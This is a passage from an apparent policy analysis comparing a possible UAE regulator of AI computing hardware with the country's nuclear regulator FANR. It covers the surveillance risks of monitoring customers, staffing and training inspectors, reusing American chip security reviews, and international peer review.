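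Monitoring customers also creates a danger that counting chips does not, because in a country without a free press, a regulator that could see what people did on rented computers might help the government watch its critics. Ansari repeats a warning from earlier researchers that an oppressive government could misuse tools such as chip registries. The law could reduce the danger by letting the regulator see only who the very large customers are and how much computing they use, and by requiring a court order for anything more.

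### Experts, foreign reviews and visiting teams

FANR filled its senior posts with people who had spent decades at nuclear regulators abroad. A compute regulator could not do this, because no country has regulated AI chips for that long. It would have to recruit from cloud companies, chipmakers, export control agencies and the IAEA. Engineers from cloud companies would understand the machines but might have to inspect a former employer. IAEA veterans would know how to verify an inventory but not how to interpret a customer's computing records.

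FANR's methods for training nationals would transfer more easily. A compute regulator could pair Emiratis with foreign specialists and offer scholarships in return for several years' service. Nationals could probably take over basic inspections within a year or two, since checking serial numbers requires much less training than judging a reactor's cooling system. Keeping them might be harder, because AI companies can pay far more than most public bodies.

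Reusing foreign reviews could also save time. But Ian Grant, FANR's former deputy head of operations, thought a regulator still had to examine each site separately and make its own judgement, World Nuclear News reported. FANR separated the standard parts of the Korean design from local conditions, and an Emirati regulator of AI compute could do the same. A given model of chip works in much the same way in Texas and Abu Dhabi, so the regulator could rely on an American security test of the hardware. It would still need to do its own full review of the building, staff, owners, customers and network connections.

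An Emirati compute regulator would currently have very little American review work to reuse. AI Spectrum India carried a statement by G42 that the company's compliance system had approval under US Commerce Department guidelines. The Korean regulator gave FANR its detailed reasoning as well as its verdict. A compute regulator would need the same from American officials; otherwise it would be taking their word. It would also have to inspect deliveries itself, because certificates can be forged, as they were in South Korea.

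Invited peer review would need no treaty, so a government could arrange it quickly. But compute, unlike nuclear safety, has no agreed standards for reviewers to apply, and few people have experience running registers and inspections. Countries that host large data centres could write a short standard together and then examine one another's records. They should publish each report by default, as the IAEA does with its reviews of nuclear infrastructure.

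The choice of reviewers would affect the credibility of their findings. Officials from other host countries would understand the work, but their governments would be buying the same chips and might not want to expose problems they shared. A team that included specialists from the supplier and from countries with no stake in the trade would be more likely to report a serious fault.
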